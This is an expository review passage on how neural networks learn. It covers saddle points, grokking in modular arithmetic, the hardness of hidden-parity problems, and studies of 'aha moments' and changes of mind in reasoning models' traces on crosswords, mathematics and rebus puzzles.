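A network with two weights and two gates can easily get trapped in a local minimum, but researchers have long suspected that large networks rarely do. A flat point is a local minimum only if the error rises in every direction from it. If the error were equally likely to rise or fall in each direction, then with ten directions only one flat point in 1,024 would be a local minimum. With a million weights there would be practically none, and almost every flat point would be a saddle, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others.

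That calculation is only a rough guide, because the directions are not independent. In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues made a more careful version of the argument and examined flat points in small networks. The points with high error tended to have more directions leading down. If large networks are similar, one that has stopped improving while its error is still high is probably near a saddle point and will eventually move away from it.

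Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that deep linear networks trained on squared error have no bad local minima, however many layers they have. The smallest example is the product ab. Its error is flat only at the saddle point, where a and b are both zero, and at the solution, where ab equals 1. The guarantee no longer holds once a penalty is added, as the closed gate shows.

Most useful networks are nonlinear, and nonlinear networks can have bad minima even without a penalty. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If the total is well below zero for every training example, slightly changing the unit's weights has no effect on the output, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. If every unit in a layer is in this state, training stops.

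Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that bad minima also occur in less extreme cases. They studied networks of 6 to 20 such units trained to reproduce the outputs of another network of the same size, so a perfect solution existed. The networks still had local minima with a higher error, and in experiments training often ended in one. Giving the network a few more units than it needed made this much rarer. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason why large networks seldom get stuck in bad minima, although this does not prove that large networks have none.

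In 2023 Pesme and Flammarion analysed two-layer networks in which each input has its own pair of multiplied weights, as in Löwe's network but without the noise or the penalty. When the starting weights are extremely small, training moves from one saddle point to the next until it reaches a solution. It stays near each saddle point for a long time, which produces a plateau, and then moves quickly to the next. A smooth process can therefore produce a series of sudden improvements without having to escape a local minimum.

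But avoiding traps does not guarantee a good encoding. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas showed in 2020 that networks trained first on random labels and then on the correct ones can fit every training example and still do badly on new ones. Regularisation prevented this, so the kind of pressure that kept Löwe's networks from using colour can also keep a network from memorising answers. Training error is the same for memorised answers and a general rule when both fit perfectly, and some networks learn the general rule only long after they fit the training examples, a delay known as grokking.

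## Modular addition and hidden parity: what gradient descent finds late or not at all

The clearest examples of grokking come from arithmetic on numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 in arithmetic modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of such sums and other operations, mostly modulo 97. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers.

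In their best-known run, the network was trained on half of the division table. It answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost everything right.

The wait depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the wait by 40% to 50%. With weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most other changes to training. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never got past memorisation in the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

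### Adding by turning

Power and colleagues noticed that some successful networks had arranged the numbers in a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what the circles were for. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data.

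The network's method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. To add 9 and 5, turn each number into an angle, 270° and 150°. Turning by one and then the other gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can store each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combine them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

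For 9 and 5, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c). It chooses 2 o'clock, which scores 1, the highest value. The score is 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network separates them more widely by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next is a turn of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these 3.2° steps, depending on the circle. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

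The network learned the circles during training. To check that it used them, Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from its output, and its error fell by 70%. When they removed the circles instead, it did worse than an even guess among all 113 answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometry in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But the details of the method can vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to different circuits.

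### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the trained network's method, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five circles contribute to the output. Excluded loss is its error on the training examples when the circles contribute nothing, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

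For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network memorised answers. From then until epoch 9,400, its ordinary error on old and new examples hardly changed, but it relied increasingly on the circles. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, what remained of the memorised answers faded and accuracy on new examples rose sharply. The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built most of the mechanism, presumably because the memorised answers had been interfering with it.

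Nanda and colleagues attribute grokking in large part to weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero. This favours the circles because they solve the whole table with smaller weights than memorisation needs. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. However, Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, so other features of training must be able to have the same effect.

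An untrained network already contains a faint trace of every possible circle, because any list of 113 numbers, even a random one, is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If strengthening one of these traces reduces the loss a little, gradient descent can keep strengthening it.

This is a clear case of representational change, because the network came to represent unrelated symbols as points on circles and addition as rotation. The change was much larger than in the hidden colour rule, where the network only had to open a gate to an input that its designers had supplied. The obstacle was a memorised solution that already gave the right answer to every training question, so the network never reached anything like an impasse. It also didn't search over encodings, except in the loose sense that several waves were present and some grew.

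### Is the jump an effect of the score?

Part of the jump in accuracy may come from counting only fully correct answers. Suppose the circles add one point to the right answer's score every 1,000 epochs, while the memorised weights give some wrong answer a lead of eight points. Accuracy stays at zero for 8,000 epochs and then becomes perfect.

But the choice of accuracy as the metric can't fully explain the sudden improvement. Test loss gives credit for near misses, and it also fell suddenly in Nanda and colleagues' network. In Power and colleagues' division run, test loss got worse between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it improved. The behaviour on new examples did change late and fast, while the mechanism behind it grew slowly.

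The internal measures also rely on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier versions of the network. Nobody could have calculated restricted loss at epoch 5,000 without knowing which five circles the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general way to predict when a jump would occur.

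Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, used a measure that doesn't require knowing the solution. They treated a network's last layer as a readout and the earlier layers as an encoder, then measured how easily the encodings of questions with different answers could be separated. Across three kinds of puzzle, roughly 5% to 50% of the improvement in separability on unseen questions came before test accuracy began to rise. This supports gradual change, but about half or more of the improvement came during or after the jump in accuracy.

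The encoding keeps changing even when accuracy is perfect. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked roughly how many dimensions a network uses to encode its numbers. In one network, this eventually fell from about 48 at the jump in accuracy to about 12, and such declines typically came more than 10,000 steps after the jump. Truong also cites a measure of the circles that settles about 1,700 steps before the jump. The timing of the representational change therefore depends on which aspect one measures.

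*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives causal evidence. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay at different points on the plateau, restored it, and recorded when the network generalised. They ran almost 240,000 such branches across three tasks. Early in the plateau, the size of the change had no consistent relation to its effect. Later, larger increases reliably brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it. In one run this pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 95%, while accuracy was still at chance. By then the interventions changed when the network generalised but had much less effect on which solution it reached.

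Lin and Wang's main task was to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. On that task, restricted loss signaled the change only about 50 epochs in advance. Their method detects the change much earlier, but it can't forecast it, because they had to run every branch to completion to find out how the timing of the change had shifted.

### Late success without a new encoding

A long delay followed by success doesn't prove that a network has changed its representation. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can happen in ridge regression, a standard statistical method that adjusts the weight given to each fixed feature but can't learn new ones. The model can fit its training data early and generalise much later, though suitable settings remove the delay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already observed such delays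 in linear regression and other models that aren't neural networks.

Delays can also result from poorly chosen training settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules. Chou and colleagues re-examined the image example, handwritten digit recognition. The training setup multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network's encodings got worse at first, and its final accuracy was about 80%, on a task where a much simpler method reaches nearly 98%. With ordinary settings the delay disappeared. Modular addition is different because researchers have identified the new encoding the network learns.

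Language models are a harder test because they see most of their training text only once and have no single table to complete. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights that sends each input through a few of its many subnetworks. For some groups of training texts, the error levelled off long before the model improved on related test questions. The delay differed from group to group, and there was no single jump in performance. During this delay, different texts began to take more similar routes through the model, which suggests that it was reusing more of the same computation.

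In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) objected that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the gains may not come from the original training alone. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million weights, and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. On five points of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy earlier when the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text than when it hadn't.

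This resembles a shift from memorised phrases to a rule, and the models' internal encoding of grammaticality also improved over the same period. But phrases that appear in ordinary text probably contain more common words, so they may be easier even for a model that memorises nothing. Muckatira and colleagues also dropped a sixth point of grammar because it showed no delay. A model that gradually learned common material and then rarer material could produce much of the pattern without changing its method.

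### A puzzle with no partial credit

Modular addition suits gradient descent because even a weak version of the right encoding helps. The hidden-parity puzzle lacks this advantage. Each example is a string of 50 random bits (zeros and ones), labeled by whether the bits in certain positions add up to an odd or an even number. The same hidden set of positions is used for every example. The learner has to predict the label for new strings, which in practice means finding those positions.

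Suppose the chosen positions are 3, 17 and 40, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 41. Its prediction is wrong whenever bits 40 and 41 differ, which happens in half of all strings. The learner has two of the three positions right but does exactly as well as a coin toss. The same is true of every wrong guess, so the learner can't tell from its score which positions to keep.

There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions from 50, and about 4.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 20. A computer checking a million choices a second would take about 0.02 seconds to try every set of 3 and about a year and a half to try every set of 20.

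Gradient descent is limited by the same lack of information, even though it doesn't have to guess whole subsets. It adjusts each weight by an average over examples. With squared error, the only part of this average that depends on the hidden positions is the correlation between the label and some quantity that the network computes. If that quantity has an average square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1. The typical correlation is therefore at most 1/140 when there are 19,600 possible subsets, and at most about one in seven million when there are 4.7 × 10¹³.

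Detecting a correlation of size c above chance takes roughly 1/c² examples. This is about 19,600 examples for three positions and 4.7 × 10¹³ for twenty, in each case about as many as there are candidates. A better network design doesn't avoid the problem. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that when gradients contain a constant amount of noise, the work must grow as a power of the number of bits, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden positions.

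### How networks find a few hidden bits

When only a few positions matter, the signal is weak but usable. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, every kind solved every version in at least a fifth of the attempts. Most of them did no better than guessing for a long time, then improved rapidly.

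The network does not seem to find the right positions by random search. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost at once, but no network did so in a million trials. The waiting time also depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on the random order of the examples. Adding units soon stopped making training faster, although it should have kept helping if each unit were an independent chance to succeed. Luck therefore matters less here than in the colour task, where random nudges had to open the gate.

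With four hidden positions, for example, the gradient for a weight depends on the label combined with the bit that the weight multiplies. If that bit is in a hidden position, it cancels out and leaves the parity of the other three hidden bits. Otherwise, the result is the parity of five bits. A unit in a new network may do little more than register whether most of the bits are ones, and this majority is slightly more correlated with parities of three bits than of five. The gradients for the four weights on hidden positions therefore differ slightly from those for the other weights.

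The tiny difference accumulates over many steps. Barak and colleagues could track it by measuring how far the weights had moved, even while the error stayed flat. They proved that, for a simplified network with at least three hidden positions and many bits, nearly all of the training time passes before the error falls even to 49%.

Gradient descent needs an amount of computation that grows much like the number of subsets, even though it does not try them one by one. When Barak and colleagues used longer strings, the computation grew faster than the small cases had suggested. With 20 hidden positions out of 50, gradient descent has almost no signal to amplify.

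### The same data, solved by algebra

The examples do contain enough information, since Gaussian elimination, a method from school algebra, quickly finds the hidden positions from very few of them. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the hidden subset and 0 if it isn't, and define s₂, s₃ and so on in the same way for the other positions. Each example then gives an equation in these unknowns, in which all that matters is whether a sum is odd or even, so 1 + 1 = 0.

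For three-bit strings, an odd label on 110 means s₁ + s₂ = 1, an odd label on 011 means s₂ + s₃ = 1, and an even label on 111 means s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first and third equations modulo 2 leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden positions are the first and third.

For strings of 50 bits, about 60 random examples almost always contain enough independent equations. Solving them takes on the order of 100,000 simple operations, whether 3 positions matter or 20. As with the mutilated chessboard, the difficulty depends on the kind of step used. The problem is very hard for gradient descent, which averages over examples, but easy for elimination, which combines particular examples exactly.

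A few wrong labels are enough to ruin elimination, because adding equations together spreads the errors to more of them. Researchers believe that sparse parities with even a little noise have no fast solution, and some cryptography relies on that assumption. The comparison therefore shows the limits of learning by averages only for clean data.

It also concerns only what gradient descent can learn from these labels, and a trained system may be able to do more. Language models have learned about Gaussian elimination from text and can write a program for it. A model that recognises the puzzle as a set of equations can therefore solve it at once, even though training a network directly on the examples would fail. The new representation comes from knowledge of other problems, much as experience with odd and even numbers helps a person with the chessboard.

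### Targets that come in steps

The puzzle also becomes easy if partial solutions earn some credit. Suppose 20 positions matter, and the label is now a total that includes one point if the first hidden bit is 1, another if the first two add up to an odd number, another if the first three do, and so on. The first point depends on a single bit, so the learner has only 50 candidates to check. The next point depends on that bit and one more, which leaves 49 candidates. Finding all 20 takes at most 810 comparisons instead of 4.7 × 10¹³. In 2021 Abbe and colleagues called such a target a staircase and proved that a form of gradient training can learn it.

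Another way to supply the steps is to train the network on the running answers as well as the final odd-or-even answer. Each running answer depends only on the previous one and one new bit. In 2022 Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that this kind of supervision makes some otherwise unlearnable problems learnable, including parity over a hidden subset. But writing out the running answers requires knowing the subset, and a learner can work out the subset from them almost directly. The result shows that gradient descent can learn a long calculation one step at a time when it is given the steps, but it doesn't show that gradient descent can discover them.

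Uneven data can also give partial credit. If each bit were zero 95% of the time instead of half, then with 20 hidden positions the label would match a bit in the subset about 56.8% of the time and a bit outside it about 55.5% of the time. Tens of thousands of examples would be enough to detect the difference. Perfectly random bits are rare outside puzzles and cryptography, which may be one reason gradient descent works so well on language and images. Barak and colleagues leave open how many practical tasks contain a part that behaves like hidden parity.

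### Would bigger networks and larger steps help?

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a different way to reach distant solutions. Gwern contrasts language models, which know a great deal but make baffling mistakes, with people, who remember little but generalise well. Gwern attributes the difference to ordinary training settling into the nearest good solution, which relies heavily on memorised facts and shortcuts.

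The remedy would be a network with more than 10 trillion weights, perhaps over 100 trillion, trained on only about 100 million words of very varied text. Its learning rate would repeatedly rise very high and fall again. The large steps are meant to "catapult" the network out of the memorising solution, while its size provides smooth paths to better ones.

Gwern calls the proposal speculative and reports essentially no research at that scale, and nobody appears to have tested it in full. Small experiments give it limited support. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), higher learning rates shortened the time networks spent memorising without generalising. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports 108 runs in which higher rates also sped up grokking, but the operations that failed to grok at low rates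 failed at high ones too.

The best-understood case of grokking doesn't fit the idea of a catapult very well either. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the circles grew for thousands of epochs while the training error stayed flat, so the network seems to have moved gradually from one solution to the other. Hidden parity is a stronger objection to the proposal. When the slope contains almost no information about the right subset, larger steps amount to more random guessing, and Barak and colleagues found that extra width soon stops helping. Still, neither puzzle has much in common with ordinary text, where partial solutions often reduce the error, so a method that can't solve parity might improve a language model.

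Gwern also suggests applying the idea to one hard problem at a time. A model would alternate between training on the problem and trying to solve it, perhaps thousands of times, which Gwern compares to incubation in people. This would change the model's weights while it works on the problem, instead of only adding to its text. But training on the same unsolved problem again provides no new information about the answer, so success would depend on what the model has already learned and on whether anything can check its attempts.

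The main proposal could be tested with less compute by using arithmetic. Gwern suggests setting aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and measuring how quickly errors on them fall as training increases. A catapulted network would support the proposal if it improved faster than an ordinary one on these problems and its weights contained a real method of arithmetic, even if it did worse on average.

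## Crosswords and rebus puzzles: changes of mind in reasoning models

Grokking changes a network's weights over thousands of training steps. A trained language model may also change its approach within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. The text it writes before answering, called a reasoning trace, sometimes seems to record such a change. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, from a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers in a fixed format without showing it any worked solutions.

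Partway through training, the model was working on this equation, in which a is a number greater than 1 and the task is to add up the real solutions for x:

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The model squared both sides twice and got an equation containing x⁴. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again.

In the part of the trace that DeepSeek published, the model squares both sides after its "aha moment" just as it did before, which doesn't show a new way of seeing the problem. The new equation is hard to solve for x, but it is quadratic in a, so the problem can be restructured by treating a as the unknown. The solutions are then a = x² + x + 1 and a = x² − x. The second would make the inner square root negative, so only the first can hold. Solving that for x gives a single answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.

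DeepSeek also used "aha moment" for a sudden rise during training in how often the model wrote "wait". The word was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and longer answers have room for more of every word. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) quotes a more modest description from DeepSeek, that the model learned to spend more thinking time on a problem.

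Doubts followed within weeks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model, before any reinforcement learning, already wrote "Aha!" and "wait" when solving mathematics problems. The trained model wrote such things more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat DeepSeek's training in which the model learned to correct itself without ever writing exclamations like "Aha!"

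### A million attempts at three kinds of puzzle

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) collected more than a million traces to find out how common real changes of approach are. They used reinforcement learning to train small models on cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems and sliding-block puzzles, in which the solver moves vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. Most of the traces came from a model with 1.5 billion weights. They saved a copy of this model every 50 training steps and had each copy attempt every test problem 32 times, eight at each of four levels of randomness. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, worked only on mathematics.

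Cryptic crosswords are a natural place to look for restructuring. The clue "Pay attention! Silent broadcast (6)" seems to be about radio, but "broadcast" is an instruction to rearrange the letters of "silent", which gives LISTEN. The solver has to stop reading "silent" for its meaning and treat it as six letters.

A trace counted as containing a shift if it included a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the plan had changed. Switching from completing the square to factoring counted, but fixing an arithmetic error did not. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges 90% of the time. Pairs of human judges agreed only 70% of the time, so it isn't always clear what counts as a change of plan.

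d'Aliberti and Ribeiro reserved the term "aha moment" for something narrower. Every earlier copy of the model had to fail the problem almost always and shift on it only rarely. In the current copy, attempts with a shift also had to succeed more often than its attempts in general. Suppose all the earlier copies failed every attempt without shifting. The current copy shifts in two of its eight attempts, and one of those two is its only success. Its success rate is then 50% with a shift and 12.5% overall, which meets all three conditions.

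By this definition, 1.79% of samples contained an aha moment. The condition about earlier copies makes that figure hard to interpret, because a model that often changed its approach and benefited from it would soon stop qualifying. Ordinary shifts are more informative; they occurred in about 6.3% of traces and mostly accompanied wrong answers.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
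|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Sliding blocks | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
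| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

### Do shifts cause wrong answers?

Outside the sliding-block puzzles, the smallest model was right in about 15% of traces with a shift and about 28% of those without. Across all three tasks, the figures are 2.6% and 16.4%, but this comparison is misleading because about five in six of the model's shifts came in sliding-block puzzles, which it almost never solved, with or without a shift.

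Models also shift more often on hard problems. On mathematics, the smallest model was 18 percentage points less accurate when it shifted, but the gap fell to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem. The remaining gap doesn't prove that shifts do harm, because a model is more likely to write "wait" in an attempt that has already gone wrong than in one that is going well.

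Crosswords, the task that most clearly calls for restructuring, were the exception. The smallest model was about twice as accurate on them when it shifted. But the advantage shrank to about 3 points when attempts at the same clue were compared, which is too little to distinguish from chance. At the highest level of randomness, shifts were associated with lower accuracy on crosswords too.

There are other reasons not to generalise from these results. The small models hardly improved during training. The smallest went from 31% to 35% on mathematics and from about 8% to 10% on crosswords in 950 steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and hardly wrote "wait" in the first 4,000. Detection also relied entirely on text, so it would miss a model that adopted a new encoding without mentioning it in its output.

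DeepSeek-R1 itself should have been a better test, but d'Aliberti and Ribeiro give incompatible figures for how often it shifted on mathematics, at most 0.25% in their main discussion and about 5% in their tables. It also got only about 54% of the problems right, while DeepSeek reported 97.3% on the same set. The mathematics prompt limited each answer to 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), while DeepSeek had allowed 32,768. If the 750-token limit applied to DeepSeek-R1, the model had little room to try one approach, abandon it and finish another. The study is good evidence that "wait" is not a reliable sign of insight, but much weaker evidence that large reasoning models never restructure a problem.

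### Making the model look again

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also tried causing a change of mind. After each ordinary attempt, they ran the model again with an added line telling it to reconsider and think step by step. The smallest model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It improved by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on sliding blocks. On smaller samples of mathematics problems, the model with 7 billion weights gained 6 points, but the one with 8 billion lost 4.

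The second attempt uses extra computation, so a fair test would compare it with other uses of the same amount. Random variation can't explain the gain, though. If the second answers were of the same average quality, about as many would change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but the model corrected 50,574 wrong answers and spoiled 23,500 right ones. The instruction may have made the model work more carefully, and it helped more when the model had been less certain of its first answer. None of this requires a new representation. Rechecking the same calculation would also raise accuracy, which might be why the gain was large in mathematics and tiny in crosswords.

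### Noticing, finding and adopting a better reading

The mathematics problems in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's study may have been poorly suited to producing changes of mind. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of problem in a small pilot with ten models. It found an average of 0.53 substantial changes of mind per rebus puzzle, 0.32 per competition mathematics problem, and 0.03 per problem from the set that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had used.

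A rebus is a picture puzzle in which the arrangement of letters, words and images stands for a word or phrase. Guo and colleagues gave eleven models 400 rebuses, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English, and the models solved between 14% and 57% of them. One English puzzle shows a large E with the letters M and A inside it. Gemini 3.5 Flash first connected this with "man-in-the-moon", then wrote "No, let us sound it out carefully" and arrived at "M A in E", or Maine, by treating the position of the letters as part of the word. A little later it wrote "Let us reconsider" but repeated the same answer. Guo and colleagues counted only the first of these as a change of mind.

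They scored a model's reading of a puzzle on whether the answer was right, how much of the relevant evidence the model had used, and how well the evidence fitted its current answer. In the Maine example, the three scores rose from 0, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 each, so the average rose from a third to 1. Scoring these separately can distinguish between noticing that something doesn't fit, finding a better reading, and keeping it, which a single accuracy score mixes together.

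Depending on the model, 33% to 67% of the traces that mentioned a conflict contained no successful revision afterwards. Qwen 3.7 Plus mentioned a conflict in 78% of its traces, but fewer than half of those traces contained a later successful revision. Qwen 3.8 Max mentioned conflicts half as often, but two-thirds of those traces contained a later successful revision, and it solved the most puzzles overall.

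Models also found better readings and then dropped them, at rates from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 to 60.2% for Doubao 2.1 Pro. These two rates are not very comparable, because a model that considers more readings has more chances to discard a good one. GPT-5.5 wrote about 150 characters per puzzle and dropped 3 of 39 better readings, while Doubao wrote nearly 14,000 characters per puzzle and dropped 653 of 1,084.

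"Better" is also defined in hindsight here, because the scoring uses the known answer. A solver that doesn't know the answer has to judge a new reading by how well it fits, and a wrong reading can fit quite well. Finding the right encoding of a rebus therefore helps only if the solver can recognise that it is right. The mutilated chessboard is easier in this respect, since a solver can check the colouring directly.

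On balance, changing an answer helped. Qwen 3.8 Max's first preferred answer was wrong on 101 puzzles and right on another 101. It corrected 23 of the wrong answers and changed 6 of the right ones to wrong ones. All eleven models were more accurate with their final answers than with their first, although for five of them the gain could be due to chance. Comparing answers within the same attempt is a better test of whether changes of mind are useful than comparing traces with and without a shift, but it still includes changes that only corrected a detail.

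Guo and colleagues relied heavily on other language models to label the traces. They also ran several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with their usual reasoning mode switched off and asked them to write out their reasoning in the reply. The results for those models therefore describe explanations given on request and may not apply to the much longer reasoning the models can do.

### Clearing the failed attempt

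A new setting can help people with a problem they failed to solve before. For a language model, the old setting includes the text of its failed attempt. Guo and colleagues tested whether deleting that text would help a model abandon a wrong answer.

They stopped two Qwen models at points where a model had settled on an answer and then written that something didn't fit. In one condition the model continued with all its earlier reasoning in view. In the other, they removed the reasoning but kept the picture, the task and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

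| | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the model kept | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 21 of 44 (47.7%) | 4 of 44 (9.1%) |
| Wrong answers it corrected | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Right answers it spoiled | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

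Clearing the text made the models much less likely to stick to a wrong answer, but they usually switched to another wrong one. The gains in correct answers were too small to be statistically reliable. Across both models, clearing led to seven more corrections, but also to eight more cases where a correct answer was changed to a wrong one, so clearing the text every time might not help. It would be more useful if there were some way to tell which answers were wrong.

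Letting go of the first idea and finding the right one were separate obstacles, as with the hint to draw outside the nine dots. The written text seems to have caused much of the models' fixation, since the weights and the picture were the same in both conditions. But the cleared version was also shorter and better organised, and either difference could have contributed.

To widen the search, Guo and colleagues then had a model make three separate attempts from the same point and had a fresh run of the same model choose among the answers. With its reasoning removed, Qwen 3.7 Plus found the right answer in at least one of the three attempts for 16 of the 60 puzzles, twice as many as with its reasoning in place. But it chose the right answer for only 10 of those 16, so three attempts did no better than one, which had given 11 correct answers.

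### Seeing the picture or knowing the trick

Another experiment tested what kind of help the models needed. Three models attempted the same 100 Chinese puzzles with only the picture, then with a description of the picture added, then with the description and a hint about how the puzzle worked.

| Model | Picture only | With a description | With a description and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 47% | 61% | 66% |
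| Qwen 3.8 Max | 63% | 73% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 55% | 53% |

The description helped all three models, while the hint added little and may have slightly hurt one of them. A simple explanation is that the models often failed because they misread the picture, not because they fixated on the wrong idea, so being told the trick was little help.

However, besides reporting what was visible, the descriptions supplied some of the new encoding, since choosing which features count is part of representing a problem. One description mentions a large black character meaning "step" and a yellow star trailing long curved lines, which points strongly to a Chinese idiom for striding along whose four characters mean "big step, shooting star". A person looking at the picture would have to decide for themselves that the character's size mattered and that the lines belonged to the star. The hints,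 by contrast, were general advice, such as to look at the number and size of things. The experiment also had no condition with the hint alone, so it can't show what the hint would have done without the description.

### New representations within a single run

A model's text is only indirect evidence of how it encodes a problem. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) as it read text that gave familiar words new relationships. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then listed the words they reached by moving repeatedly at random to a neighbouring word, and gave the model this list without mentioning the grid. The model had to continue the list with a word that could come next.

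At first the model encoded the words according to their ordinary meanings. As the list grew, words that were neighbours on the grid moved closer together in its internal activity, until a plot of the 16 words looked like a slightly distorted grid. To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between neighbours. For three words in a row, with internal positions of 0, 5 and 1 along a line, the total would be 25 + 16 = 41. If the positions changed to 0, 1 and 2, the total would fall to 2.

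The total reached its lowest point shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Events occurred in a similar order in modular addition, where the circles formed before accuracy jumped, but here no weights changed. Copying word pairs from earlier in the list couldn't explain how accuracy rose. When Park and colleagues altered the internal activity along the main directions of the grid, the model's predictions changed, which suggests that the model was using the new arrangement.

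The old encoding sometimes remains dominant. In another test, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a ring in a scrambled order. The usual Monday-to-Sunday order remained the most prominent pattern in the model's activity, and the new order appeared as a weaker pattern alongside it. The model still learned to predict the scrambled order well, so it could evidently hold two encodings of the same words and use the less prominent one.

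This is direct evidence that a representation can change within one run, but it falls well short of insight. The model wasn't stuck, and the list supplied the new structure through many examples. A simpler process might also produce part of the pattern. In these lists, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid. If the model's activity for each word retains a trace of the previous word, the activity for neighbouring words will become similar on average, and a grid can emerge without the model representing one.

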